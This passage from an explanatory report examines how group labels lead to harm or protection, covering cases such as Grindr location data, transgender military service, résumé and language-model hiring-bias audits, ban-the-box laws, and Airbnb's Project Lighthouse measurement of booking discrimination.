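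In June 2026 the Court asked Turkey whether dismissing civil servants by decree and banning them from public service for life had been lawful and proportionate, so a larger decision may follow. It had introduced special procedures that January for the large number of such cases expected.

### A priest and purchased app data

In July 2021 Jeffrey Burrill resigned as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, its most senior administrative post. *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, was about to report regular use of Grindr, a gay dating app, on his phone.

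The site had obtained data that apps collect and advertising companies trade. The data contained no names, but it gave each device a number and recorded where and when the device used an app. *The Pillar* looked for a device that appeared at places connected with Burrill and found one that had been at his workplace, his official residence and a family lake house. Very few people share all three, so the places were enough to identify him. Police in Egypt had to trick Grindr users into meeting them, whereas *The Pillar* could identify Burrill without contacting him.

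Grindr first said that the alleged activity was technically infeasible. In 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that location data from Grindr users had been on sale through advertising networks since at least 2017. Burrill sued Grindr in 2024, accusing it of failing to protect his data, and the company said it would contest the claims.

Catholic priests promise celibacy, and *The Pillar* presented its story as being about a senior official who broke that promise. A priest who used a dating app to meet women might also have had to resign. But the data could expose Burrill only because Grindr users are mostly gay or bisexual men, so the app's name served as a group label. Without that label, his employers would probably not have found out. Burrill resigned before the story was published, so there is little doubt about what prompted his resignation.

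*The Washington Post* reported in 2023 that a group of conservative Catholics in Colorado had spent at least $4 million on data from Grindr and other dating apps, and had shared information about priests with bishops. It is not publicly known how many priests lost posts as a result, or how many bishops checked whether the data was accurate.

### Transgender troops in the United States

In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order against military service by transgender people. In February the Pentagon disqualified anyone with a diagnosis, history or symptoms of gender dysphoria, which is distress from a mismatch between a person's gender and their sex at birth. Federal judges blocked the policy in March, but the Supreme Court allowed the government to enforce it from 6 May while the cases continued.

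The government first asked people to label themselves by coming forward. Active-duty troops had until 6 June to do so, and those who did could receive about twice as much separation pay as people removed later. Officials said in May that about 1,000 had begun to leave voluntarily. They also said medical records showed 4,240 people in the active forces, National Guard and reserves diagnosed with gender dysphoria. If all those leaving were among the 4,240, about 3,200 had not yet come forward.

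After the deadline, the Pentagon planned to find the others through routine health checks and medical records. It told commanders who knew of someone with the condition to order a review of that person's file. A case could therefore start with a colleague's knowledge or a commander's suspicion, though a record was often the evidence that confirmed it. People with a diagnosis were also under pressure to volunteer because they knew the military already had it on file.

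Transgender people got most of these diagnoses to obtain treatment and official recognition of their gender, at a time when the military let them serve openly. After the policy changed, the diagnoses made them much easier to find than people who had never told a doctor they were transgender.

The government said the condition was incompatible with the mental and physical demands of service. Critics replied that many of the people affected had served for years, often with good records. In August 2025 the Air Force required its separation boards to recommend removing anyone with the diagnosis, so the boards could not consider how well that person did their job. Under the policy the diagnosis itself was the reason for removal, whereas in Turkey the use of ByLock was treated as a sign of something else people were suspected of.

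### Drivers locked out by face checks

Software that does not label people by group can also lead to people losing their work. Uber, the taxi and delivery company, asks some drivers and couriers to take a photograph of themselves before starting a shift. Software compares it with the photograph on their account to stop people from sharing accounts. This is a form of identification, and it can harm drivers and couriers when the software fails to recognise them.

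Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxford, lost access to his Uber Eats account in 2021 after the company told him that his photographs did not match. He brought a race discrimination claim with support from Britain's equality regulator and received a settlement in 2024. Uber denied that automated face checks had caused this and said that people reviewed such decisions, a dispute the settlement did not resolve.

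In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that a driver in Hyderabad, India, could not log in to Uber after shaving his head. Several transgender drivers in the United States had similar trouble in 2018, when their faces no longer resembled their old account photographs. This could happen without Uber knowing that they were transgender. Deleting every group label from its records would not have helped them, but staff who could compare the photographs and quickly reopen their accounts would have.

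## Experiments that change only the visible label

A researcher can test the effect of a label on hiring by sending an employer two equally good job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and seeing which one gets a reply. The effect is harder to test in a case like the Turkish purge, because nobody can rerun the purge with one teacher's name taken off the list of ByLock users.

Economists call this a correspondence experiment. Researchers assign names to résumés at random, so over thousands of applications the two groups have, on average, the same schooling, experience and spelling mistakes. If the difference in reply rates is too large to be luck, it must come from the name. Here the harm is not hearing back, so the share of applications with a minority name that get no reply estimates R₁, and the same share for the other applications estimates R₀. These are averages, so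 they can't show whether a particular applicant missed an interview because of their name.

Researchers can use this method only to study harms mild enough to inflict in an experiment. The experiments use names, club memberships and website tags as labels, and they measure callbacks and sales, not violence, surveillance or dismissal. A recruiter who skips a résumé takes little risk and may hardly notice doing it, so a gap in callbacks is a poor guide to how many recruiters would dismiss a colleague, and a worse one to how many would attack a neighbour.

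### A name at the top of a résumé

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with résumés adapted from real ones on job websites. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to interviews, but the actors differed in many small ways and knew the purpose of the study. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to choose first names that were much more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as Black names, although they were distinctively Black in the records.

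Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Résumés with white names got a callback 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with Black names 6.45 per cent. The white rate was 3.2 percentage points higher, or about 50 per cent higher in relative terms. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

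A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

A name can suggest more than race, and employers might have assumed that Lakisha came from a poorer family than Emily. To check, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up what share of mothers of babies with each name had finished high school. Within each group, names with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks. But with only about 200 résumés for each female name and 70 for each male name, this check could easily have missed a modest effect of class.

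Kline, Rose and Walters ran a far larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies, usually eight per job. Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The researchers found no clear evidence that contact rates varied among the Black names or among the white names, which makes it less likely that the social class a name suggests explains the gap.

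The white advantage in this experiment was about 9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in 2004. Very large companies may discriminate less than others, so the difference does not prove that American employers have become much fairer. Kline and colleagues cite a 2017 review of American experiments in which white applicants typically received 36 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants.

Individual companies also differed widely from the average. The fifth of companies with the widest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a statistical rule expected to produce only about one false positive among them. They could do this only because they had recorded a race for every invented applicant. Companies that called applicants back from a few central telephone numbers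 had much smaller gaps than those that called from many different ones.

Male and female names did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Anyone who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that a gender label made no difference.

Some of the résumés listed a high-school club for lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer students. Listing the club made no significant difference to the contact rate overall. It cut the rate by 1.6 percentage points among white applicants but did not lower it among Black applicants. Fewer than one in ten résumés listed the club, so these estimates are less precise than those for race.

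All these employers were shown the label. In *Can Social Media Lead to Labor Market Discrimination?*, Manant, Pajak and Soulié (2017) sent more than 800 applications from two fictitious candidates whose origins were apparent only from their Facebook profiles. Over a year, the two candidates' callbacks differed by 37 per cent, so some employers must have looked at the profiles. Those who did not look cannot have contributed to the gap, so it must have been wider among those who did. This résumé experiment comes closest to the situation of a person described in a searchable database, because it tests whether employers find the label at all.

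### When a language model reads the résumés

Researchers can test language models in the same way without wasting recruiters' time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) follows the design of Kline and colleagues but has language models judge the applicants, using 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for 6,006 real job advertisements. Such audits are now common, and their results differ on which group the models favour.

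Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured white names in 85 per cent of the tests and female names in 11 per cent. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites this study as confirmation that newer systems reproduce many of the disparities in older hiring software. But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that an audit of 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay found that models favoured white women's names.

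In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a racial bias in the other direction. Several leading models preferred Black candidates to white ones and women to men, with differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates. Vohra and Ravikiran, whose work the same 2026 review describes, found no reliable difference. They announced 36 comparisons in advance, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without such a correction, 36 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about two false positives even if names had no effect. This may explain some of the conflict between smaller studies.

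The results also depend on whether researchers ask a model to rate applicants or rank them. Suppose a model gives a résumé 80.1 points with a white name and 80.0 with a Black one. The gap in ratings is trivial, but if the model has to rank the two, it may put the white candidate first every time. Vohra and Ravikiran found that switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as switching the applicant's demographic group.

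Audits also differ in how they signal group membership. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also summarises a study of 14.8 million prompts in which Tonneau and colleagues compared several cues for the same group. The cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and switching cues could reverse the direction of the apparent bias. A model that treats an applicant named Lakisha unfavourably might not do the same to an applicant who lists a Black students' association.

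In simple test prompts, Karvonen and Marks could suppress the bias with an instruction not to discriminate, but it came back when they added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. The models in these studies also come from different companies and years, and developers train many of them to avoid discrimination. That training could overcorrect and produce a preference for the groups it was meant to protect, though none of these results shows that it did.

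An employer therefore cannot assume that an audit of one model with one prompt applies to its own screening software. With human recruiters, a Black applicant whom one prejudiced company turns away can try another, and Kline and colleagues found that the worst discrimination was concentrated in a minority of companies. But if thousands of employers used the same model in the same way, a small preference would affect the applicant's chances at all of them. That does not seem to have happened in the 2022 experiment, where gaps varied little between the firms that supplied companies' hiring websites.

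### Dislike and guesswork

Economists have two main explanations for why a label changes how people treat someone. In taste-based discrimination, an idea Gary Becker developed in the 1950s, employers dislike a group and will give up some profit to avoid its members. They may also be acting on the dislikes of their staff or customers. In statistical discrimination, employers use group membership as a proxy for something the résumé does not show, such as reliability, and they need not dislike anyone. American law forbids employers to discriminate in either way.

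The two can produce the same gap in callbacks, but they respond differently to information. Take an employer who worries about criminal records. A simple formula for how much an applicant seems to be worth is:

perceived value = v − cq − d

Here v is the value of the applicant's qualifications, c is the cost the employer attaches to a criminal record, q is the probability that the applicant has one, and d is the employer's dislike of the applicant's group. An employer who thinks records are more common in one group will assign its members a higher q. Proof of a clean record reduces q to zero for everybody, which removes the part of the gap due to q but does not change d.

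Bertrand and Mullainathan found a wider gap between white and Black applicants among those with strong qualifications, which fits neither account well. The statistical account predicts that good qualifications would help Black applicants most, because they should leave employers less to guess. The taste-based account also predicts a narrower gap among strong applicants, because the employer loses more by rejecting them. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that busy recruiters may stop reading when they see a Black name, before they reach the qualifications.

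The later experiment offers more support for taste-based discrimination. Racial gaps were larger in industries where staff deal with the public, as expected if employers were anticipating their customers' prejudices. They were smaller at more profitable companies, as Becker's theory predicts if prejudice costs money. But these are only correlations, and Bertrand and Mullainathan had found no larger gap in jobs with more customer contact.

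### Hiding criminal records

A change in American hiring law provided a more direct test. Many job application forms had a box to tick if the applicant had a criminal conviction. Campaigners wanted to "ban the box", partly to help Black men, who are more likely to have convictions. By 2016 more than 150 local governments and about half the states had banned it in some form. Employers under these laws can usually still check an applicant's record, but only later in the hiring process.

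Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, some before and some after laws there barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. They varied the applicants' names and whether they had a felony conviction. When the forms still asked about criminal records, employers called back 13.4 per cent of men without a conviction and 8.2 per cent of men with one.

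J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* gives the results by race for companies that had to remove the box:

| | White applicants called back | Black applicants called back | White advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 11.5% | 10.7% | 7% |
| After the law | 14.8% | 10.4% | 43% |

White men with convictions gained a great deal, while Black men without convictions lost callbacks because they could no longer show employers that their records were clean. With the box, employers knew the value of q in the formula, and race made little difference, which suggests that d was small at these companies. When the box was removed and they had to guess q, the racial gap grew about sixfold. This is the clearest support for statistical discrimination in any of these experiments.

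But the employers did not guess well. Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants had a high-school diploma or a GED, a certificate for people who did not finish high school. Having a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, but employers treated the two qualifications alike. They relied on race instead, and apparently overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race. Prejudice can affect what people believe about a group as well as whether they like it, so the two accounts are less distinct than the formula implies.

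Agan and Starr could assign names and convictions at random, but they could not randomly assign which companies the law affected. An earlier version of the paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), acknowledges that the study is therefore not a pure experiment. To address this, they compared the affected companies with similar ones that had never asked about convictions, which should account for anything that changed at both kinds of company over the same months.

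Whether the laws reduced Black men's employment is less certain. Doleac and Hansen concluded in 2020, using two large household surveys, that the laws reduced employment among minority men. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected mistakes in how that study had recorded the laws. After the corrections, one survey still gave a similar result, but the other, with a much larger sample, no longer showed a significant effect.

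The callback results matter to the question of targeting because they show that when a label is removed, employers guess at the missing information. Those guesses may count against people whom the label would have protected.

### Anonymous résumés in France

The American employers could still see names. In 2006 France passed a law requiring larger companies to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the rules needed to enforce it. The public employment service instead ran a voluntary trial in 2009 and 2010, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. The 1,268 candidates they followed were real job seekers, unlike the fictitious applicants in the other studies.

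Companies with more than 50 employees could choose whether to take part. Those that did were randomly assigned to receive either ordinary résumés for a vacancy or anonymous ones, which left out the candidate's name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family details. The researchers counted candidates as belonging to a minority if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

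Anonymity put these candidates at a greater disadvantage. With ordinary résumés, they were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. With anonymous résumés, the gap was 13 points. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

The most likely reason is that the 62 per cent of companies that agreed to take part were already more willing to interview minority candidates than those that refused, and anonymity prevented them from favouring these candidates. They had also been more forgiving of gaps in a minority candidate's work history. A recruiter might overlook a year without work if the applicant lived in a district with few jobs, but when the address was hidden, that year counted against the applicant.

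Both accounts of discrimination can explain this result if employers favoured minority candidates. Some employers may have wanted to help these candidates, which would make d negative. Others may have inferred something favourable from a candidate's background. The trial cannot separate these motives. It also cannot show which of the deleted details mattered, because the employment service removed them all together.

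The trial also provides little evidence about employers who do discriminate. Companies like the 23 that Kline and colleagues identified would have had no obvious reason to volunteer, and anonymous résumés might well help applicants there. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* notes that a compulsory scheme could have had quite different results. The French government nevertheless dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of the trial.

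### A label that brought customers

In June 2020 the American review site Yelp began letting users search for Black-owned businesses and added a label to the pages of businesses whose owners asked for one. Earlier studies had mostly found that customers buy less when they learn that a seller belongs to a minority. Aneja, Luca and Reshef (2023), in *The Benefits of Revealing Race*, found the opposite for restaurants in seven large American cities.

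After a restaurant received the label, its Yelp page got about 25 more views a week, on top of an average of 37. Revenue from orders placed through Yelp rose by $20 a week from a similar base. Location data from mobile phones suggested that in-person visits rose by about 10 per cent. This is probably a better measure of the benefit, since people can look at a page without buying anything and most restaurants do little of their business through Yelp.

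This was not a randomised experiment, and the timing was a problem because Yelp introduced the feature just after a police officer killed George Floyd, when protests had made many Americans want to support Black-owned businesses. But restaurants that received the label much later also gained, and Black-owned restaurants without it did not. A label for Latinx-owned businesses, launched that September, increased online traffic by 60 per cent, according to WashU's *Research reveals corporate strategy to support Black-owned businesses, avoid backlash* (2025). These comparisons make it likely that the label caused most of the increase. Yelp supplied the data, and one of the researchers had worked for the company as a consultant.

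The gains were largest in areas that had voted for the Democratic candidate in 2016 and where residents scored lower on a test of unconscious racial bias. Most of the new customers seem to have been white. This fits the taste-based account, except that the taste was for supporting Black owners. A statistical explanation is also possible, since diners might take the label as a clue to the kind of food on offer. But that explanation makes little sense for Wayfair, an online furniture shop where Aneja and colleagues found a similar effect.

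A search feature can also help a restaurant in a city where many people are prejudiced, because the restaurant gains from the customers who seek it out, whereas a job applicant with a Black name has to get past whichever recruiter reads the résumé. Hostile people can use the same search, and sales figures are a poor way to detect them, because revenue would probably still rise if the label brought in dozens of new diners and one person who smashed a window.

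Some owners never asked for the label. Yelp's software also added a business to the search results if at least two reviews described it as Black-owned, and nobody checked whether the reviewers were right. These restaurants gained about as much as those whose owners had applied. Any restaurants that reviewers had wrongly described as Black-owned presumably gained customers too.

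## What is lost when groups are not labelled

Not labelling groups would be the simplest protection against targeting, because nobody can misuse a label that does not exist. But Katzman and colleagues point out that without group tags, members of a group are less visible, and so are the wrongs that others have done to them. Suppose a tagger describes a photograph of suffragists marching for the vote as "people", "walking" and "street". Every tag is correct, but a blind person who hears them will not learn that the marchers were women, or that they were marching because the law treated women worse than men.

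A system can also label some groups but leave out another. An image tagger might recognise Christian objects but have no tag for a menorah, a Jewish candelabrum. Katzman and colleagues count both kinds of omission as erasure.

One argument is that the choice of whether to tag people by group should depend partly on how the tags will be used. Developers of a social media platform might leave some group tags out, while developers of a tool for blind people might keep them and accept some errors. In practice, the two uses are hard to separate. Search engines can index the descriptions that a website stores for blind visitors, so a stranger could use them to look for pictures of the group.

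### Discrimination that nobody can count

An organisation that does not know who belongs to a group cannot easily check whether it treats that group worse. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) report in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local agencies often left it out. Until the data improved, it was hard to see how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

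In the United States, most mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, so regulators can compare refusal rates by race. For most other loans, the law forbids lenders to ask, so anyone looking for discrimination has to guess race from names and addresses.

Companies often avoid data on people's group membership even where the law allows it. Xiang (2022), in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, cites interviews in which people who test software for bias said their legal departments often stopped them from collecting or using such data. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest one reason is that a company may be easier to sue if it discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it.

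Researchers can detect some discrimination by inventing people, as in the hiring experiments, instead of labelling real ones. Edelman, Luca and Svirsky did this on Airbnb, a website where hosts rent out homes to travellers. They reported in 2017 that hosts accepted guests with distinctively Black names about 16 per cent less often than otherwise identical guests with white names. But Airbnb could not learn from their experiment how often real Black guests failed to get a booking, or whether a later change to the website had helped them.

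### Project Lighthouse

In 2020 Airbnb began to measure this in the United States with a system called Project Lighthouse. Hosts react to what they see, so the company wanted to know what race a guest appeared to be, not how guests described themselves. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, set out the steps:

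1. An analyst counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. Software blurs the counts so that no guest has a unique combination. In a small example, one guest has one acceptance and one rejection, and another has one acceptance and two rejections. The software gives each of them 1.5 rejections. It deletes a guest whose 11 acceptances would stand out.
3. Airbnb gives each remaining guest a random number. It puts the numbers, first names and profile photographs into an encrypted file that only an outside partner can open, and discards its own record of which number belongs to which account.
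4. The partner's staff look at each name and photograph and record the race they perceive. They send back only the random numbers and the races.
5. Airbnb adds the races to the blurred counts. If everyone with the same counts has the same race, software changes some of the races at random, so that knowing a guest's counts does not reveal their race with certainty.
6. Airbnb deletes the random numbers and the files it exchanged with the partner. The remaining data disappears automatically after 30 days.

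Airbnb required people, not software, to judge race. It thought software that classifies faces by race needed more scrutiny from civil rights and privacy groups, and its early research suggested that inferring race from surnames and addresses was not accurate enough.

Basu and colleagues wanted to ensure that someone who stole the race data could not target guests much more easily than someone who had only their names and photographs. This is close to comparing R₁ with R₀. A thief could already judge a few guests' race from their photographs, so the main danger was a ready-made list covering many guests.

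The design leaves some privacy risk. If 19 of 20 guests with the same counts were white, someone who stole the data could guess that any one of them was white and would probably be right. The outside partner also holds names, photographs and races together for a time, so guests have to rely on its honesty and security. Blurring the counts makes small changes in the racial gap harder to detect. In simulations, the smallest change Airbnb could reliably detect grew by up to 20 per cent, though the company could offset this by studying more bookings.

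### The booking gap

Airbnb first applied the system to a random sample of 750,000 booking requests from 2021. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares the results with those for 2023:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful requests, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Successful requests, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |

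Black guests' booking requests on Airbnb failed 46 per cent more often than white guests' in 2021, and 37 per cent more often in 2023. Airbnb emphasises that the gap in success rates nearly halved over that period, but much of that progress came from bookings becoming easier for everyone.

The group data also helped explain the gap. Guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews from earlier stays, and guests with reviews find it easier to book. In 2018 Airbnb began hiding guests' photographs until a host accepted the booking, but it reports that this narrowed the gap only slightly. Hosts could still see first names, which were enough to produce a difference in the 2017 experiment.

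Airbnb attributes part of the later improvement to letting more guests use Instant Book, which does not require a host's approval, and to making unanswered requests more prominent on hosts' screens. It also made it easier for travelling companions to earn reviews. None of these changes requires anyone to know a particular guest's race, but the company needed racial data to find out whether the gap was shrinking. Two yearly averages cannot show how much each change contributed.

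Airbnb has since extended the system to other parts of its service, according to *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes ways to check whether blurring has destroyed the information an analyst needs. One is to measure the correlation between the original numbers and the blurred ones. In the small example above, the correlation is a perfect 1.00 for acceptances but only 0.58 for rejections, so a study of rejections would lose much more information.

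Airbnb has been slower to publish results. In September 2026, its *2024 update* page still presented the 2024 report as the latest, so outsiders do not know whether the gap has continued to narrow. Complaints have also continued. *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026) reports that a Black woman in Georgia is suing the company and a property owner for racial discrimination. To decide the case, the court needs evidence about her own request, which a national average cannot provide.

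### Unseen and mis-seen

Xiang, who leads work on AI ethics at Sony, argues that people gain little protection from surveillance by staying out of the photographs that developers use to train face recognition. People who are "unseen" by a system can still be "mis-seen", in Xiang's terms, because police can use the software on them anyway. If few training photographs show people of colour, the software will tend to make more mistakes about them.

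Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, in 2019 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. He spent ten days in jail and paid nearly $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence. His case shows that people can still be jailed because of unreliable software, but it doesn't establish that more varied training photographs would have prevented the match.

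Xiang distinguishes between the photographs used to train a facial recognition program and those the program searches. Training photographs teach the software to compare faces and don't have to be labelled with names, while photographs in a police database are linked to particular people. Staying out of the database protects people from being identified. They don't get that protection by staying out of the training set, and if a whole group stays out, the software may make more errors on its members.

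The argument is most persuasive when people need the software to work well. A self-driving car has to detect every pedestrian, whatever their skin colour. In Florida, people claiming unemployment benefit had to wait two to six hours for a video call if software could not verify their faces. Xiang accepts that banning police face recognition would remove the conflict in that case.

Attempts to build more representative training sets have caused problems. In 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of photographs that used measurements of skin colour and facial proportions in place of racial labels. The photographs came from Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to this use, which led to lawsuits against other companies that used the collection. For another collection, FairFace, developers paid online workers to guess people's race, gender and age, and discarded a picture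 if no two workers agreed. Xiang warns that this could remove multiracial, non-binary or transgender people from the collection.

### The risks of collecting group data

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that enthusiasm for fairer software has led people to overlook the dangers of collecting group data, though they do not oppose all such collection. One danger is that people are put in the wrong group. Asking people to state their own group usually gives the most accurate answers, but many decline to answer. Paying staff to label people gives fuller data but is expensive. Using software to infer people's groups is cheaper but the least reliable.

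An accurate label can also be unsuited to its purpose. If a woman describes herself as Latina but landlords take her for white, or the reverse, an audit based on her own answer may miss how landlords treat her. A broad category such as "Asian American and Pacific Islander" combines many communities, so a good overall average can hide poor health or schooling in one of them.

Another risk is that data collected for one purpose will be reused for another. In 2019 the US government developed a tool called PATTERN to estimate which prisoners might reoffend and what support they needed. In March 2020 officials began using it to decide whom to move from prison to home confinement during the pandemic, although nobody had collected the data for that purpose. This new use at least gave some prisoners a chance to leave prison. The reuse of the Dutch registration forms described earlier was far worse,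 because officials used statistics from them to challenge people's exemptions from deportation.

Andrus and Villeneuve also fear that fairness could become an excuse for wider surveillance, especially of communities that the authorities already watch closely. People may respond by hiding information that would help them. Andrus and Villeneuve cite Grindr, where far fewer users shared their HIV status after learning that the company had passed such data to analytics firms. Data about some people can also expose others. US immigration authorities bought phone location data to study how undocumented immigrants move around, and the patterns could help agents find people who never shared anything.

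Finally, whoever holds the data can decide what counts as discrimination. Airbnb chose to measure booking success, and it chooses when to publish the results. A company could in principle pick a measure it does well on and ignore the rest.

These are mostly warnings supported by individual cases, and Andrus and Villeneuve do not estimate how often these harms occur. Some of the risks also arise only if auditors keep data they could delete. Andrus and Villeneuve note that interviews and other small studies can sometimes reveal unequal treatment without a large database, though a gap of 1.4 percentage points in Airbnb's bookings would have been hard to detect that way.

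### What people say about being labelled

For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, including three technology designers, about software that estimates gender from pictures, video or sound. The interviewees' views were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that a machine could recognise something so personal, and worried about their privacy and about what might happen if the software misgendered them.

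In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, programs that read text and image descriptions aloud. The participants were also Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, non-binary or transgender, so they had reason to care both about hearing descriptions and about how others described them. Many wanted descriptions to mention race, gender or disability when it was relevant to the picture. They were wary of guesses by strangers or software, and tended to prefer words chosen by the person shown.

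Both studies interviewed a small number of people chosen for their particular experience, so they cannot show how common these views are. They also asked about different things, and their findings conflict less than they first appear to. The people in the first study objected to software deciding their gender, while those in the second wanted information that sighted people get at a glance. If a description leaves out a person's skin colour, sighted viewers can still see it, and only blind people go without that information.

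Whether a person or software writes the description therefore matters. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares Facebook's policies on race and gender in automatic image descriptions with the practice of museums, where staff write descriptions by hand. A curator can often look up how the person in a portrait described themselves, which software cannot do if it has only the picture.

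### Four questions about a label

Arguments for and against labelling are often about different kinds of label. These can differ in who sees the label, whether it can be traced to a particular person, who chose it, and whether the person labelled can withdraw it.

| Label | Who sees it | Leads to a person? | Who chose it | Can the person withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived race in Project Lighthouse | The partner and a few Airbnb staff | Hard to trace after Airbnb discards the link | The partner's staff | No, but Airbnb deletes it |
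| Race in a description people write of their own photograph | Anyone who finds the picture | Usually | The person shown | Yes, but copies may remain |
| "Black-owned" on Yelp, at the owner's request | Anyone | Yes | The owner | Yes, but others may remember it |
| "J" on a Dutch identity card | Police and officials | Yes | The occupiers | No |
| Uyghur alarm on a street camera | Police | Yes, through a place and time | Software | No |

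Auditors with access to data like Airbnb's can measure discrimination without a public list of names, which removes much of the apparent conflict between labelling groups and protecting their members. Katzman and colleagues want recognition for the suffragists, which does require a public label, but that label can describe an event without adding anything to a private person's file.

However, group data can still be used to harm people after names are removed. When the area or group is small, a total can be almost as useful to a persecutor as a list of names. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by small area, in some cities down to the block. The counts included no names, but they helped the army plan the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

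Some benefits are also available only to people who identify themselves. The Georgia woman cannot bring her case anonymously by relying on a national average, and Hofmann, the researcher with a fainting disorder, could not get an air-conditioned room without telling the university who needed it.

Letting people choose their own labels works well for image descriptions, but an audit of how hosts treat guests requires data on how the hosts perceive them. A group can also choose its own labels. Andrus and Villeneuve describe Indigenous tribes in the United States that collect their own data and reject "blood quantum", an outside rule that defines membership by how much of a person's ancestry is Indigenous. A tribe's own definition may be fairer, although someone it excludes could still object.

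Leaving out a label protects members of a group only if enough people outside the group leave it out too. For example, a form might have an optional question about religion. If 90 of a minority's 100 members leave it blank, but only 10 of the other 900 people do, nine out of ten blank answers come from the minority, and a blank becomes a proxy for belonging to it.

The ability to withdraw a label is the hardest condition to guarantee, because nobody can recall every copy of a record and a trusted institution can change its policy. When the American military adopted a policy against transgender troops, those troops could not remove old diagnoses from their medical records. But many would not have received treatment without those diagnoses.

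## Ways to stop a label from being used against people

There can be safeguards at any of the four links between a label and a harm. Software companies can decline to create the label, and auditors can check that no one can use it to identify a particular person. The law can forbid anyone who holds the label from sharing it. If those safeguards fail, other countries can try to deny equipment to the police forces and companies that use labels to persecute people.

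### Withdrawing the tags

In February 2020 Google's image-tagging service, Cloud Vision, began labelling people "person" instead of "man" or "woman". VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes the company's reason, that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", which is essentially Keyes's objection. A few months earlier, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder had published tests of commercial services on more than 2,000 Instagram pictures. Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis* reports that the software misgendered trans men about 30 per cent of the time and non-binary people every time.

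In June 2022, Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that the company's face analysis service would stop estimating gender, age and emotion, and stop reporting smiles, hair and make-up. New customers could not use these features from then on, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft was worried about accuracy and about misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services.

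Microsoft kept the same features for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. Microsoft could still make the labels, but it now decided who received them. Customers could also keep using its face recognition, which identifies people, if Microsoft approved their application.

Nobody appears to have measured whether either withdrawal protected anyone from harm. Chinese police had their own suppliers, and other customers could easily go elsewhere. Biometric Update's *Tech giants pressured to follow Google in removing gender labels* reports that Microsoft, Amazon and IBM were still selling gender labels weeks after Google's change. Anyone can also download DeepFace, a free program that estimates age, gender and race from a photograph, and no company can withdraw the copies people already have. The withdrawals probably did most to stop developers from using a gender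 tag simply because the service supplied one.

### Models that decline to answer

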